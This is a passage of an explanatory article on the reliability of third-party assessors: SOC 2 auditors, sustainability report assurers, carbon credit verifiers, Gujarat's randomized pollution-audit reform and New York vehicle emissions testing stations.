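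The council and the card brands reply that an assessment describes one moment, and that a company can fall out of compliance the next day. Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Visa's statement is weak evidence that the standard or its assessors work, though it is a good reason not to treat a certificate as a guarantee. Suppose a standard has 250 requirements, and a well-run company meets each of them on 99.5 per cent of days. If lapses are independent, the company meets all 250 on only about 29 per cent of days (0.995 to the power of 250). Investigators arriving on a random day would find a violation at about seven in ten such companies, whether or not there had been a breach.

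A better test would be whether the weakness that let the intruders in already existed when the assessor visited. If it did, the assessor missed it or the standard did not cover it. Heartland was first breached around the end of 2007, before Trustwave completed the assessment. But the thieves reached the payment network later, so the date of the first breach alone does not show what a careful assessor should have found.

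### What an accountant's signature adds

Businesses also often ask software companies that hold their data for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An accountant examines the measures the software company uses to protect its systems and data, and gives an opinion on whether they work. The report can cover any combination of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of processing.

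The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) runs the SOC 2 scheme. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an interview in the institute's own Journal of Accountancy, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki says that a SOC 2 report is an examination, not a certification. The examination provides the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. Those who sign the reports must hold a state licence, follow professional standards and obey a code of conduct that covers independence. On paper, SOC 2 has nearly all the safeguards that the other trades in these markets lacked.

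Accountants also inspect one another. Firms in the AICPA's peer review programme need a review once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Outside accountants examine the firm's quality controls and read a selection of its files. A firm with serious deficiencies may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review completed work.

The pressure on this system comes from companies that sell compliance software, which connects to a supplier's systems and collects the evidence an accountant needs, so nobody has to pass around screenshots. Dozens of vendors now compete for this business, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes some that promise results in weeks or even hours. Most of the newer vendors are not accountancy firms and cannot sign reports, so some send their customers to networks of small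 firms that can. Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, said "you can compare any five of their reports" and find them identical except for the client's logo.

O'Brien and the article's other critics give a persuasive account of the incentives, although they work for firms that lose business to these vendors and so have a commercial reason to complain. Suppose a small accountancy firm signs 300 reports a year and one vendor sends it 240 of those clients. If the firm holds up one of those clients' reports because evidence is missing, it risks losing all 240 rather than the usual one, because the vendor can send its customers elsewhere. An ethics article in the Journal of Accountancy warned members in April 2026 about contracts that shift control, professional judgement or access to evidence towards the vendor, or that make the firm financially dependent on it.

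Ordinary peer review was badly suited to catching boilerplate SOC 2 reports, because one can look respectable on its own and the reviewer notices the copying only by reading a second. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may compare several files, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody adapted them to the client, the work does not meet professional standards.

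This works better the more of a firm's output is boilerplate. If every file is boilerplate, reviewers can expose the firm with any two. If half are, a random sample of five files will include at least two boilerplate ones 81 per cent of the time. If only a tenth are, the chance falls to 8 per cent. Reviewers should do better than this if they choose the files with the shortest timelines.

The AICPA also has experts re-examine some of the peer reviewers' work. It says this has improved both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, but the article gives no figures. Peer review does not cover people who avoid it, so they have to be found some other way. Pawlicki said that accountants who sign fraudulent reports without enrolling in peer review, and people who sign while pretending to be accountants, are breaking state law.

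### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 the dispute over cheap SOC 2 reports turned to Delve, a compliance software start-up, when anonymous posts on the newsletter site Substack accused it of fraud. Delve was founded by two MIT dropouts, had joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and had reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the central allegations, which are unproven: that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and for the security standard ISO 27001, and that it steered customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports.

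Delve denied the allegations. It said that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and alone issued final reports, that customers could bring their own auditor, and that standard templates are normal in the industry. The Tech reports that in a video on 3 April the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and blamed fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. Y Combinator and Delve parted ways at about the same time.

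Delve also made concessions. UDLAP, a Mexican university that summarised TechCrunch's reporting, says the company promised to remove substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. One founder, Karun Kaushik, said that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which is not an admission of fraud. Several customers did not wait for a ruling. Inc. reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival platforms.

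If the allegations are true, the licence failed in its purpose, which was to guarantee that a competent and independent accountant had looked at the evidence. If they are false, Delve's defence still shows how much the system depends on a licensed auditor's signature, because the company answered doubts about its reports by saying that licensed auditors had issued them. A customer reading a report could confirm that the signer held a licence, but not how long the signer had spent on the work.

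Licensing gives the accountancy profession standards by which it can call a copied report deficient, and state boards to which people can report the signer. TRUSTe's reviewers had no such board. Still, the order of events in 2026 reflects poorly on the profession. Practitioners described the template reports in the AICPA's magazine in February and the anonymous posts followed in March, but the new instructions to peer reviewers did not come until May.

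Even those instructions target copying, which is the easiest kind of shallow work to spot. A vendor's software could vary the wording and sample sizes between clients, and invented evidence can look as tidy in a file as real evidence. Only rechecking the client's systems would detect this. Delve's offer of free repeat audits could serve this purpose if firms outside its network did them and published how often their findings differed from the originals.

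## Sustainability consultants, report assurers and carbon credit verifiers

In many countries anyone may check a company's sustainability report, whereas only licensed accountants may sign SOC 2 reports. Sustainability reports cover matters such as carbon emissions, accident rates and the make-up of the workforce. Accountancy firms, engineering firms and small consultancies compete to assure them. Accountants are used to tracing figures back to records, and they belong to professional bodies that can discipline them. Engineers are more likely to notice when a refinery reports too little carbon for the fuel it burned. A small consultancy may know the industry well but be accountable only to its clients.

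Many firms that assure sustainability reports also advise companies on how to write them. Suppose a firm's consulting arm designs a method for a retailer to estimate its suppliers' emissions, and the firm's assurance arm then has to decide whether the method is sound. A critical finding would embarrass colleagues and put both the consulting and assurance fees at risk.

In 2005, the accounting researchers Brendan O'Dwyer and David Owen published an early critical study of assurance statements in reports shortlisted for a British and European award. They found that managers kept a good deal of control over the assurance process. Accountants tended to give cautious, narrow opinions on whether the data matched the company's records, while consultants were more willing to comment on the company's performance. It is hard to tell from this which profession did better work, because a narrow opinion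 can rest on more careful checks than a broad one.

Researchers including Giovanna Michelon, Dennis Patten and Andrea Romi have looked for evidence of assurance quality in restatements, which are corrections to figures in earlier reports. But a restatement can reflect well or badly on an assurer. Suppose a mining company raises last year's emissions from 50,000 to 60,000 tonnes because it had left out a power plant. Last year's assurer missed the omission, but if this year's assurer found it, the restatement is also a sign of rigour. If the figure changed only because the company adopted a new way of estimating methane, the restatement would reveal little about either assurer. A lack of restatements is also ambiguous, because the company's figures may be accurate or its assurer may not have checked them properly.

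### Limited and reasonable assurance

Most assurers of sustainability reports give limited assurance. They ask managers how the company compiled its figures, look for odd changes from last year and follow up anything suspicious. They then state that nothing has come to their attention suggesting the report is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, the level of a financial audit, requires much more evidence, such as tests of the company's controls and samples of its original records. The assurer then gives a direct opinion that the report is right.

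The wording of a limited opinion is honest, but an assurer who checks less is less likely to notice errors. Suppose a company adds up the emissions of 200 sites, and 20 of them have each left out a boiler. An assurer who checks the fuel records of five sites at random has a 41 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. Checking 30 sites raises that chance to 97 per cent.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes audit standards used in many countries, published ISSA 5000, a standard for this work, in November 2024. It covers both levels of assurance and takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. A companion ethics standard, IESSA, takes effect at the same time and sets independence rules similar to those for financial audits, including limits on assuring information that the assurer's own firm helped prepare.

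Both standards are meant for all assurers, accountants or not, but the boards that wrote them cannot fine anyone or stop anyone practising. The standards become binding when a law, a professional body or a contract requires them. An accountant who breaks them may face a disciplinary hearing, while an engineering firm that adopted them voluntarily and breaks them mainly risks its reputation and a dispute with its client, unless a regulator or accreditation body also enforces them.

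The European Union has gone furthest in making assurance compulsory, although it has since cut back its plans. Its sustainability reporting directive began with limited assurance and was due to require reasonable assurance later. In the "omnibus" changes agreed in December 2025, legislators dropped the move to reasonable assurance. They also restricted the reporting and assurance duties to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, whereas the original law would have covered many companies with little more than 250 employees.

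Each member state decides whether to let firms other than auditors do this compulsory work. A state that allows this must accredit the firms and hold them to requirements equivalent to those for auditors, including quality checks, investigations and penalties. An engineering firm there can lose the right to assure these reports. Companies below the thresholds can still hire anyone to check a voluntary report.

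### How a forest becomes a carbon credit

A company's emissions are at least something that happened, and an assurer can compare them with fuel bills. A carbon credit also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Under REDD+, a family of schemes for protecting tropical forests, a credit passes through several hands:

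1. A developer plans a project, such as paying guards to patrol a forest, and picks a methodology, which is an approved set of rules for calculating credits.
2. The developer, often with a consultant's help, forecasts how much forest would disappear without the project. This forecast is the baseline.
3. A validator checks the plan and the baseline against the methodology.
4. After the project has run for a while, the developer measures how much forest has actually disappeared.
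5. A verifier checks those measurements.
6. A registry reviews the file and issues credits for the difference between the baseline and the measured loss.

The developer chooses the validator and the verifier from a list of firms that the registry has approved, and pays them both. The registry also earns more when it issues more credits.

In a hypothetical example, a project protects 100,000 hectares of forest, and clearing a hectare would release 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For the baseline, the developer estimates that the forest would lose 1,000 hectares a year without the project. It would actually have lost 300 a year, and with the project it loses 200.

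Credits issued: (1,000 − 200) × 400 = 320,000

Real reduction: (300 − 200) × 400 = 40,000

Seven out of eight credits represent no reduction, even though the project did save 100 hectares. The verifier can confirm correct figures for the size of the forest, the carbon in its trees and the 200 hectares lost. The validator could have questioned the baseline, but only by disputing a forecast. If the methodology let the developer base that forecast on a region with more roads and farms, the validator had no breach of the rules to report.

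### Testing the baselines

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) compared the baselines of real offset projects with later deforestation in similar forests that had no project. An earlier draft covered 27 projects in six countries. For each project site, the researchers weighted other areas in the same country so that their combined history of deforestation matched the site's before the project began. They then used later deforestation in this "synthetic control" to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project.

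Only six of the 26 sites in the final analysis showed evidence of reduced deforestation. Developers of 18 projects with enough public data had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. The synthetic controls supported 5.5 million of these, or 6.2 per cent. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects by November 2021, nearly three times the reductions the researchers considered real.

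The researchers suggested three possible reasons for the inflated baselines. Developers may have honestly expected past deforestation to continue, the rules generally fixed baselines for ten years even if conditions changed, and some developers may have exaggerated to sell more credits. The researchers could not tell from their data how much each contributed.

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) made three main objections to the Science paper and called for it to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to an advisory group at Verra, the largest voluntary registry.

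The first concerned the satellite data, which miss some deforestation and report some that never happened. If both kinds of error are equally common in the project and the control, then

measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate).

In one study of drier African forests, the data showed 19 per cent of real deforestation and wrongly marked 8 per cent of stable forest as cleared, so the measured benefit of a project there would be 11 per cent of the true benefit. In wet tropical forests, where the rates were 83 and 0.2 per cent, the measured benefit would be about 83 per cent of the true benefit.

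The second objection was that many controls were poor matches. One project in the Democratic Republic of Congo protected dense rainforest, but three of its four comparison areas were mostly savanna. The matching also ignored distance to roads, an important cause of deforestation. Two stricter tests checked whether each control had followed its site's earlier deforestation, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. Removing one step of the matching reversed the results for seven sites.

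Finally, Mitchard and colleagues identified two calculation errors in the Science paper. The main one was comparing real reductions with the 89 million credits developers expected instead of the roughly 65 million that registries issued. Correcting both errors raised the share of real credits only from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent. Adjusting the corrected share for satellite errors in wet forests would raise it to only about 12 per cent, but the adjustment for dry African forests would multiply the corrected share by nine. The dispute therefore depends heavily on the quality of the satellite data and the matches at each site.

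Later research makes it unlikely that over-crediting is due only to one team's method. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, by Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large projects caused much of the excess, and without the nine biggest the ratio was about 4. The evidence is not fully independent of the earlier study, because West co-wrote the paper and two of the six evaluations were West's.

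Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection that public satellite data miss deforestation that developers can see. In 36 project areas, a public dataset showed more deforestation than the developers' own maps, with a median of 0.26 per cent a year against 0.17. This undermines the objection as a general claim. It doesn't settle the argument about West's African sites, because the researchers used a different dataset and the developers had not reported deforestation in their reference areas, the places they based their forecasts on.

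The more likely causes were the choice of reference area and the forecasting. Reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest left, so they were probably under more pressure from loggers and farmers. The researchers attribute slightly more of the excess to forecasting than to the choice of reference area, but this breakdown covers only 17 projects and is very uncertain.

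Their results reflect better on the projects than on the credits, since 36 of the 44 projects appeared to have reduced deforestation at least somewhat. Julia Jones, one of the researchers, told the University of Cambridge that "bad credits" need not mean "bad projects".

### Wind farms, stoves and waste gas

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, looked beyond tropical forests. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, and included only studies that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land or households outside the scheme. For each type of project, they calculated

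share of credits that are real = *A* × (*B* − *P* − *L*) / *C*.

*B* is the emissions that would have occurred without the project, *P* the emissions with it, *L* any emissions it pushed elsewhere, and *C* the number of credits. *A* measures additionality on a scale from 0 to 1. A project is additional if it would not have gone ahead without money from credits. In the invented forest, *A* is 1, *B* is 120,000, *P* is 80,000, *L* is zero and *C* is 320,000, so 12.5 per cent of the credits are real.

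| Project type | Real share of credits | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction | Farms with credits were no less profitable than farms without them |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction | Owners enrolled land that they were already logging lightly |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated stove use and fuel savings |
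| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Plants made more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Unrealistic baselines |
| Destruction of HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% | Plants made more waste gas, but to a lesser extent |

Overall, less than 16 per cent of the credits represented real reductions. Of 972 million credits, about 812 million did not.

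The total is less certain than it looks. Probst and colleagues counted wind power and US forest management as zero because the studies found no statistically significant effect, but a small real effect could have gone undetected. On the other hand, most of the studies covered only some of the ways a project can earn too many credits, so the real share could also be lower. Two research teams that assessed the same 26 tropical forest projects put the real share at 10.5 and 18.5 per cent. Both found that most of the credits were unjustified, but their estimates had a correlation of only 0.4, so they disagreed about which projects were better.

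The waste gas projects are a real case of correct measurements producing bad credits. HFC-23 and SF6 are powerful greenhouse gases, and plants earned credits for destroying them. Two Russian SF6 projects abruptly increased their waste gas when destroying it became profitable, to as much as 85 times the standard value for such plants. A verifier could have correctly measured the gas destroyed, but the rules rewarded plants for destroying gas they need not have made.

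### The United Nations suspends its validators

Many of the wind and gas projects earned their credits under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme for projects in developing countries. Its validators worked under closer supervision than most assessors in unlicensed markets. The CDM Executive Board accredited them, spot-checked their offices and could reject projects the validators had approved.

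In late 2008, the board suspended the Norwegian firm DNV, which had validated close to half of all registered projects. A spot check had found five breaches of procedure, according to Energy Risk's *UN suspends carbon credit verifier DNV*. DNV made corrections, and the board reinstated it by February 2009. In September 2009, the board suspended the British arm of another large firm, SGS, and later reinstated it.

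The case of the German firm TÜV SÜD in March 2010 was more serious. The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* records that the firm had approved some projects despite its own doubts about their additionality. The board questioned whether the firm could give an opinion free from "undue pressure". It also objected that TÜV SÜD treated three months' work in a technical area as enough experience. The firm had six months to correct these problems or lose its accreditation.

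Suspended firms could not submit new projects, but they could continue much of their work under existing contracts. An analyst quoted in Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* expected no immediate effect on prices, because the UN's backlog was so large that other credits would replace TÜV SÜD's.

In *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)*, a report for the environmental group WWF, Schneider and Mohr (2010) graded the five busiest validators from A to F by how often the board accepted projects that the validators had approved. The best, TÜV Nord, got a D. Across all validators, the board accepted only 36 per cent of projects without a review or corrections, down from 41 per cent in the previous year's rating, and rejected 7 per cent, up from 6 per cent. The board may have become stricter, so these figures do not prove that validators got worse,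 but they provide no evidence that suspensions made validators better.

The suspensions may have been too brief and too rare to change much. The board had also adopted thresholds for poor performance, but Schneider and Mohr calculated that a validator could wrongly approve 60 per cent of its projects as additional before triggering a spot check. In 2012 the UNFCCC, the UN's climate change body, drafted a procedure to hold validators liable for faulty reports caused by negligence or fraud.

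Schneider and Mohr graded validators on how well they satisfied the CDM's board, which applied the CDM's own rules. A validator that always agreed with the board might therefore still have approved bad projects. For example, Chinese wind farms earned credits under those rules, although Probst and colleagues found no significant evidence that the farms were additional, meaning that they needed the credits to be built.

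### A careless verifier or a bad rule

Suppose the project in the invented forest lost 250 hectares but the developer reported 200. A verifier who accepted that figure without checking satellite images would approve another 50 × 400 = 20,000 unjustified credits. A more careful verifier would have prevented those, but not the 280,000 that came from the baseline.

The best-documented case of careless auditing in Verra's carbon credit program concerns 37 projects in China that were supposed to cut methane from rice fields by changing how farmers flooded them. Verra rejected all 37 in August 2024 after its review found overstated project areas, weak evidence of additionality and too little evidence that the farmers had changed their practices. It had already issued 4.56 million credits to 25 of the projects.

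Verra gave the four auditing firms 15 days to present a plan to prevent such failures. It found their reports inadequate and in March 2025 suspended them from auditing forestry and farming projects (Verra, 2025). One of the four, TÜV Nord, was the highest-rated validator in Schneider and Mohr's table, though its suspension applied only to projects in China. Verra's *Update on Compensation for VCU from Rejected Rice Cultivation Projects* (2025) says that the developers still owed compensation for about 4 million of the credits as of January 2025.

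Verra requires every auditor to have accreditation under an international scheme, and it can penalise auditors or refuse their reports whether they are accountants, engineers or foresters. But a suspension from Verra does not take away an auditor's right to work elsewhere, as losing a state licence could.

The rules for the rice projects were also a problem. Verra stopped accepting their methodology in March 2023, before it rejected the projects, and has since been developing a new one with clearer guidance on measuring methane. Failures can therefore come from both the verifier and the rules, and a back-check would help to separate the two. A second verifier using the same rules might find a smaller rice field, which would show that the first was wrong. If the second verifier confirms every figure but a comparison with similar land shows no benefit, the rules were wrong.

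Some failures lie between the two, because the rules gave developers choices. Swinfield and colleagues found that for most forest projects, another approved methodology, or different settings in the same one, could have produced a more believable baseline. A developer who picked the most generous option broke no rule, and neither did a validator who accepted it. A tougher validator could have challenged some of these choices, so it matters who pays the validator.

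### Whether auditors can save offsets

Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that auditors chosen and paid by developers can't be expected to guarantee that credits are real. Giles formerly led enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Coglianese is a law professor. They point to unconscious bias as well as the financial conflict of interest. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, they describe experiments in which auditors favoured an imaginary client even when no money was at stake. Requiring auditors to explain their reasoning to a panel made the bias worse.

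They consider carbon credits especially vulnerable because setting baselines involves so much judgement and because nobody in the market wants fewer credits. Developers sell them, registries charge fees on them, and buyers want them cheap. Giles doubts that more supervision can help, because an auditor would never be hired again if it rejected as many credits as the research suggests it should.

Giles and Coglianese also examined 95 Verra projects that the registry or researchers had already found to be seriously over-credited. Twenty-one of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra had worked on at least one of these projects, across 305 audits. They take this as a sign that the problem goes beyond a few bad firms.

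Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that the projects were chosen because they had failed, that some involved alleged fraud by developers, and that four auditors had handled most of the faulty validations. The two counts are compatible, since many firms can be involved while a few handle most of the faulty validations. Giles and Coglianese never claimed that the sample was representative. But with 305 audits shared among 33 firms, most firms might well have worked on at least one bad project even if few were careless. Comparing these audits with the same firms' work on sound projects would be more revealing.

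Verra also defends the client-pays model as normal in almost every regulated industry and asks who else would pay. Developers could still pay if the registry collected their fees and assigned the auditors, perhaps at random. But Verra's own fees depend on the number of credits, so it too has a reason to prefer lenient auditors.

Its most important argument is that an auditor's job is "not to invent the rules" but to check whether a project has followed them. The auditors' trade association agrees and says that the registry is responsible for the credits. This is a good defence of a verifier who correctly measured a forest with an inflated baseline. But Giles and Coglianese point out, in a reply that REDD-Monitor reprinted in *Caveat emptor*, that the argument contradicts the assurances given to buyers, including Verra's claim that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real".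 Buyers who believed that claim thought someone had checked whether the baseline was realistic, but the auditor had only checked whether it followed the rules.

Paying auditors differently would therefore solve only part of the problem. An auditor on a government salary might have visited the rice fields or challenged a generous choice of reference area, but would still have had to approve the waste gas credits if the rules allowed them.

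Since 2024, Verra has scored auditors on accuracy and consistency, and those that score poorly must improve or face suspension. Under its new forest methodology, developers no longer set the baseline. Data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits calculate it from average deforestation across a whole region in recent years.

Swinfield and colleagues welcome this but warn that it still relies on a forecast. Deforestation in regions without projects has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 per cent, and developers may sign up mainly where they expect deforestation to fall anyway. The researchers would instead issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forests over the same period. A second assessor could then repeat the comparison, but the dispute over West's controls shows that assessors might still disagree about which forests are similar.

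## Field evidence on who chooses and pays the assessor

Verra defended the client-pays model for carbon verifiers partly by asking who else would pay them. The Indian state of Gujarat tried an alternative for pollution auditors in 2009 and 2010. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared it with the old arrangement in an experiment. Plants were assigned to the new scheme at random, so later differences between the two groups are good evidence of the scheme's effects.

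### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then sent a report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board.

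Gujarat already had strict rules on paper, including something close to a licence for auditors and compulsory rotation of audit firms. The board certified audit teams, whose members needed relevant science or engineering degrees, and recertified them every two years. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

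Low audit prices were a sign that the rules were not working. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

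### The new scheme

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 in the old scheme and put 233 in a new one, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
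3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning the plants, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

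Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old scheme. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so the comparison shows how they worked when they expected no check.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerned particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gases. Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants emitted between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. The back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, compared with 59 per cent in the back-checks.

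Economists call a cluster of readings just below a limit "bunching". Real emissions depend on a plant's fuel, machinery and workload, so honest readings should usually be spread out. An auditor who invents a reading can pick any number, but one above the limit could lose the auditor the client and a very low one might attract attention, so the safest choice is slightly below the limit.

Bunching can also occur without false reporting. Plants might spend just enough on pollution control to comply, or the government might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because reporting a default figure was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

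Advance notice alone probably doesn't explain the low audit readings. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, while back-checkers arrived unannounced, so plants could have cleaned up for the day of the audit, and an honest auditor might have measured unusually low emissions. But auditors in the new scheme also gave notice, and their readings were much closer to the back-checks. The table shows approximate results for all the pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

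| Share of readings | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

In the old scheme, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new scheme cut this share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Under the new scheme, auditors still reported about twice as many readings just below the limit as the back-checks found.

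In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both schemes at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new scheme than at plants in the other, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so a harder certification exam would not have solved the problem.

### Cleaner water and the worst polluters

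About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports a 28 per cent reduction in air and water pollutants combined. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

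The average effect also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. It fell by nearly half when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings. However, they had good reason to believe those readings, because other samples from the same plants were also high.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where they found one above ten times the limit. More accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where plants expected severe penalties.

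The new scheme also did little about missing reports. About three in ten plants filed no audit in the first year, and the figure was the same in the second. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, but others risked the penalty.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the new scheme received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one caused the effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe an assigned auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor can gain from a reputation for leniency, which works against the back-checks. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, even an assigned auditor has reason to skip it.

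The evidence is weaker for two parts of the new scheme, pay for accuracy and back-checks. Auditors in the new scheme reported pollution 0.26 standard deviations higher at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at that point, which might explain some of the increase. In the old scheme, auditors reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants, which suggests that the risk of a check matters even without pay for accuracy.

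The size of the effect may not carry over to other trades. Gujarat's old scheme was so weak that almost any serious reform might have helped, and assessors who already do most of the required work have less room to improve. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Adoption in Gujarat and across India

According to 3ie, which supported the study, Gujarat's board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can decide who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL describes these two changes but does not mention back-checks or pay for accuracy. If Gujarat adopted only these two changes, its scheme lacks parts of the package that the experiment tested.

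India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be certified and registered, and that let the government ban auditors who falsify data. One rule calls for random assignment, but another lets auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company under audit. Unless the ministry's guidelines resolve this, some companies may still be able to choose their auditors. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary published by Law and Other Things, also warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine auditors' credibility.

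### Licensed garages that compete for drivers

New York State licenses the garages, car dealers and petrol stations that test vehicle emissions, but drivers choose which one to use. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these facilities from 2007 to 2010. They measured local competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each one, an average of 1.6.

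Of all cars tested, 93 per cent passed. The pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher with each additional competitor, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Since only 7 per cent failed, this amounts to turning about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor seemed to matter about three times as much as the average competitor. The researchers estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests if no station had had a competitor nearby.

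Stations had a financial reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year. Most stations also sold repairs, so losing a customer could mean losing that income too. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year.

Areas with many stations might have had higher pass rates for reasons other than competition, so the researchers looked at cases where competition should matter less. Some stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby, and neither did pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. At stations in their first year, which still had to win customers, the effect of each competitor was about four times as strong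 as at established ones.

A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which finish only after someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two unfinished checks, while newer cars were allowed only one, so the older cars were easier to cheat on. Competition clearly affected pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect for the newer ones. A tighter test may therefore limit leniency even when customers still choose the assessor.

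Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove causation, because the locations of new stations were not random. But any other explanation would have to account for all of these patterns.

The state enforced its licensing rules. In 2010, officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, including at least one at every station. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, which affected fewer than 2 per cent of stations. Licensing let the state punish dishonest stations, but they still had a reason to please drivers.

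Fixing the price didn't remove the incentive to be lenient either. New York set the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not attract drivers with a discount, and leniency was one of the few things they could still offer. Gujarat's new scheme also fixed the price, but auditors could not win business by being lenient because plants could not choose their auditor.

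The undercover visits to German car repair shops found less fraud where shops had more competitors. That is compatible with these results because the two kinds of bad work harm different people. A driver who pays for an unnecessary repair is harmed and has reason to go elsewhere, but a driver whose polluting car passes is better off, and the people who breathe the fumes cannot choose the garage.

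### Factory auditors and familiar suppliers

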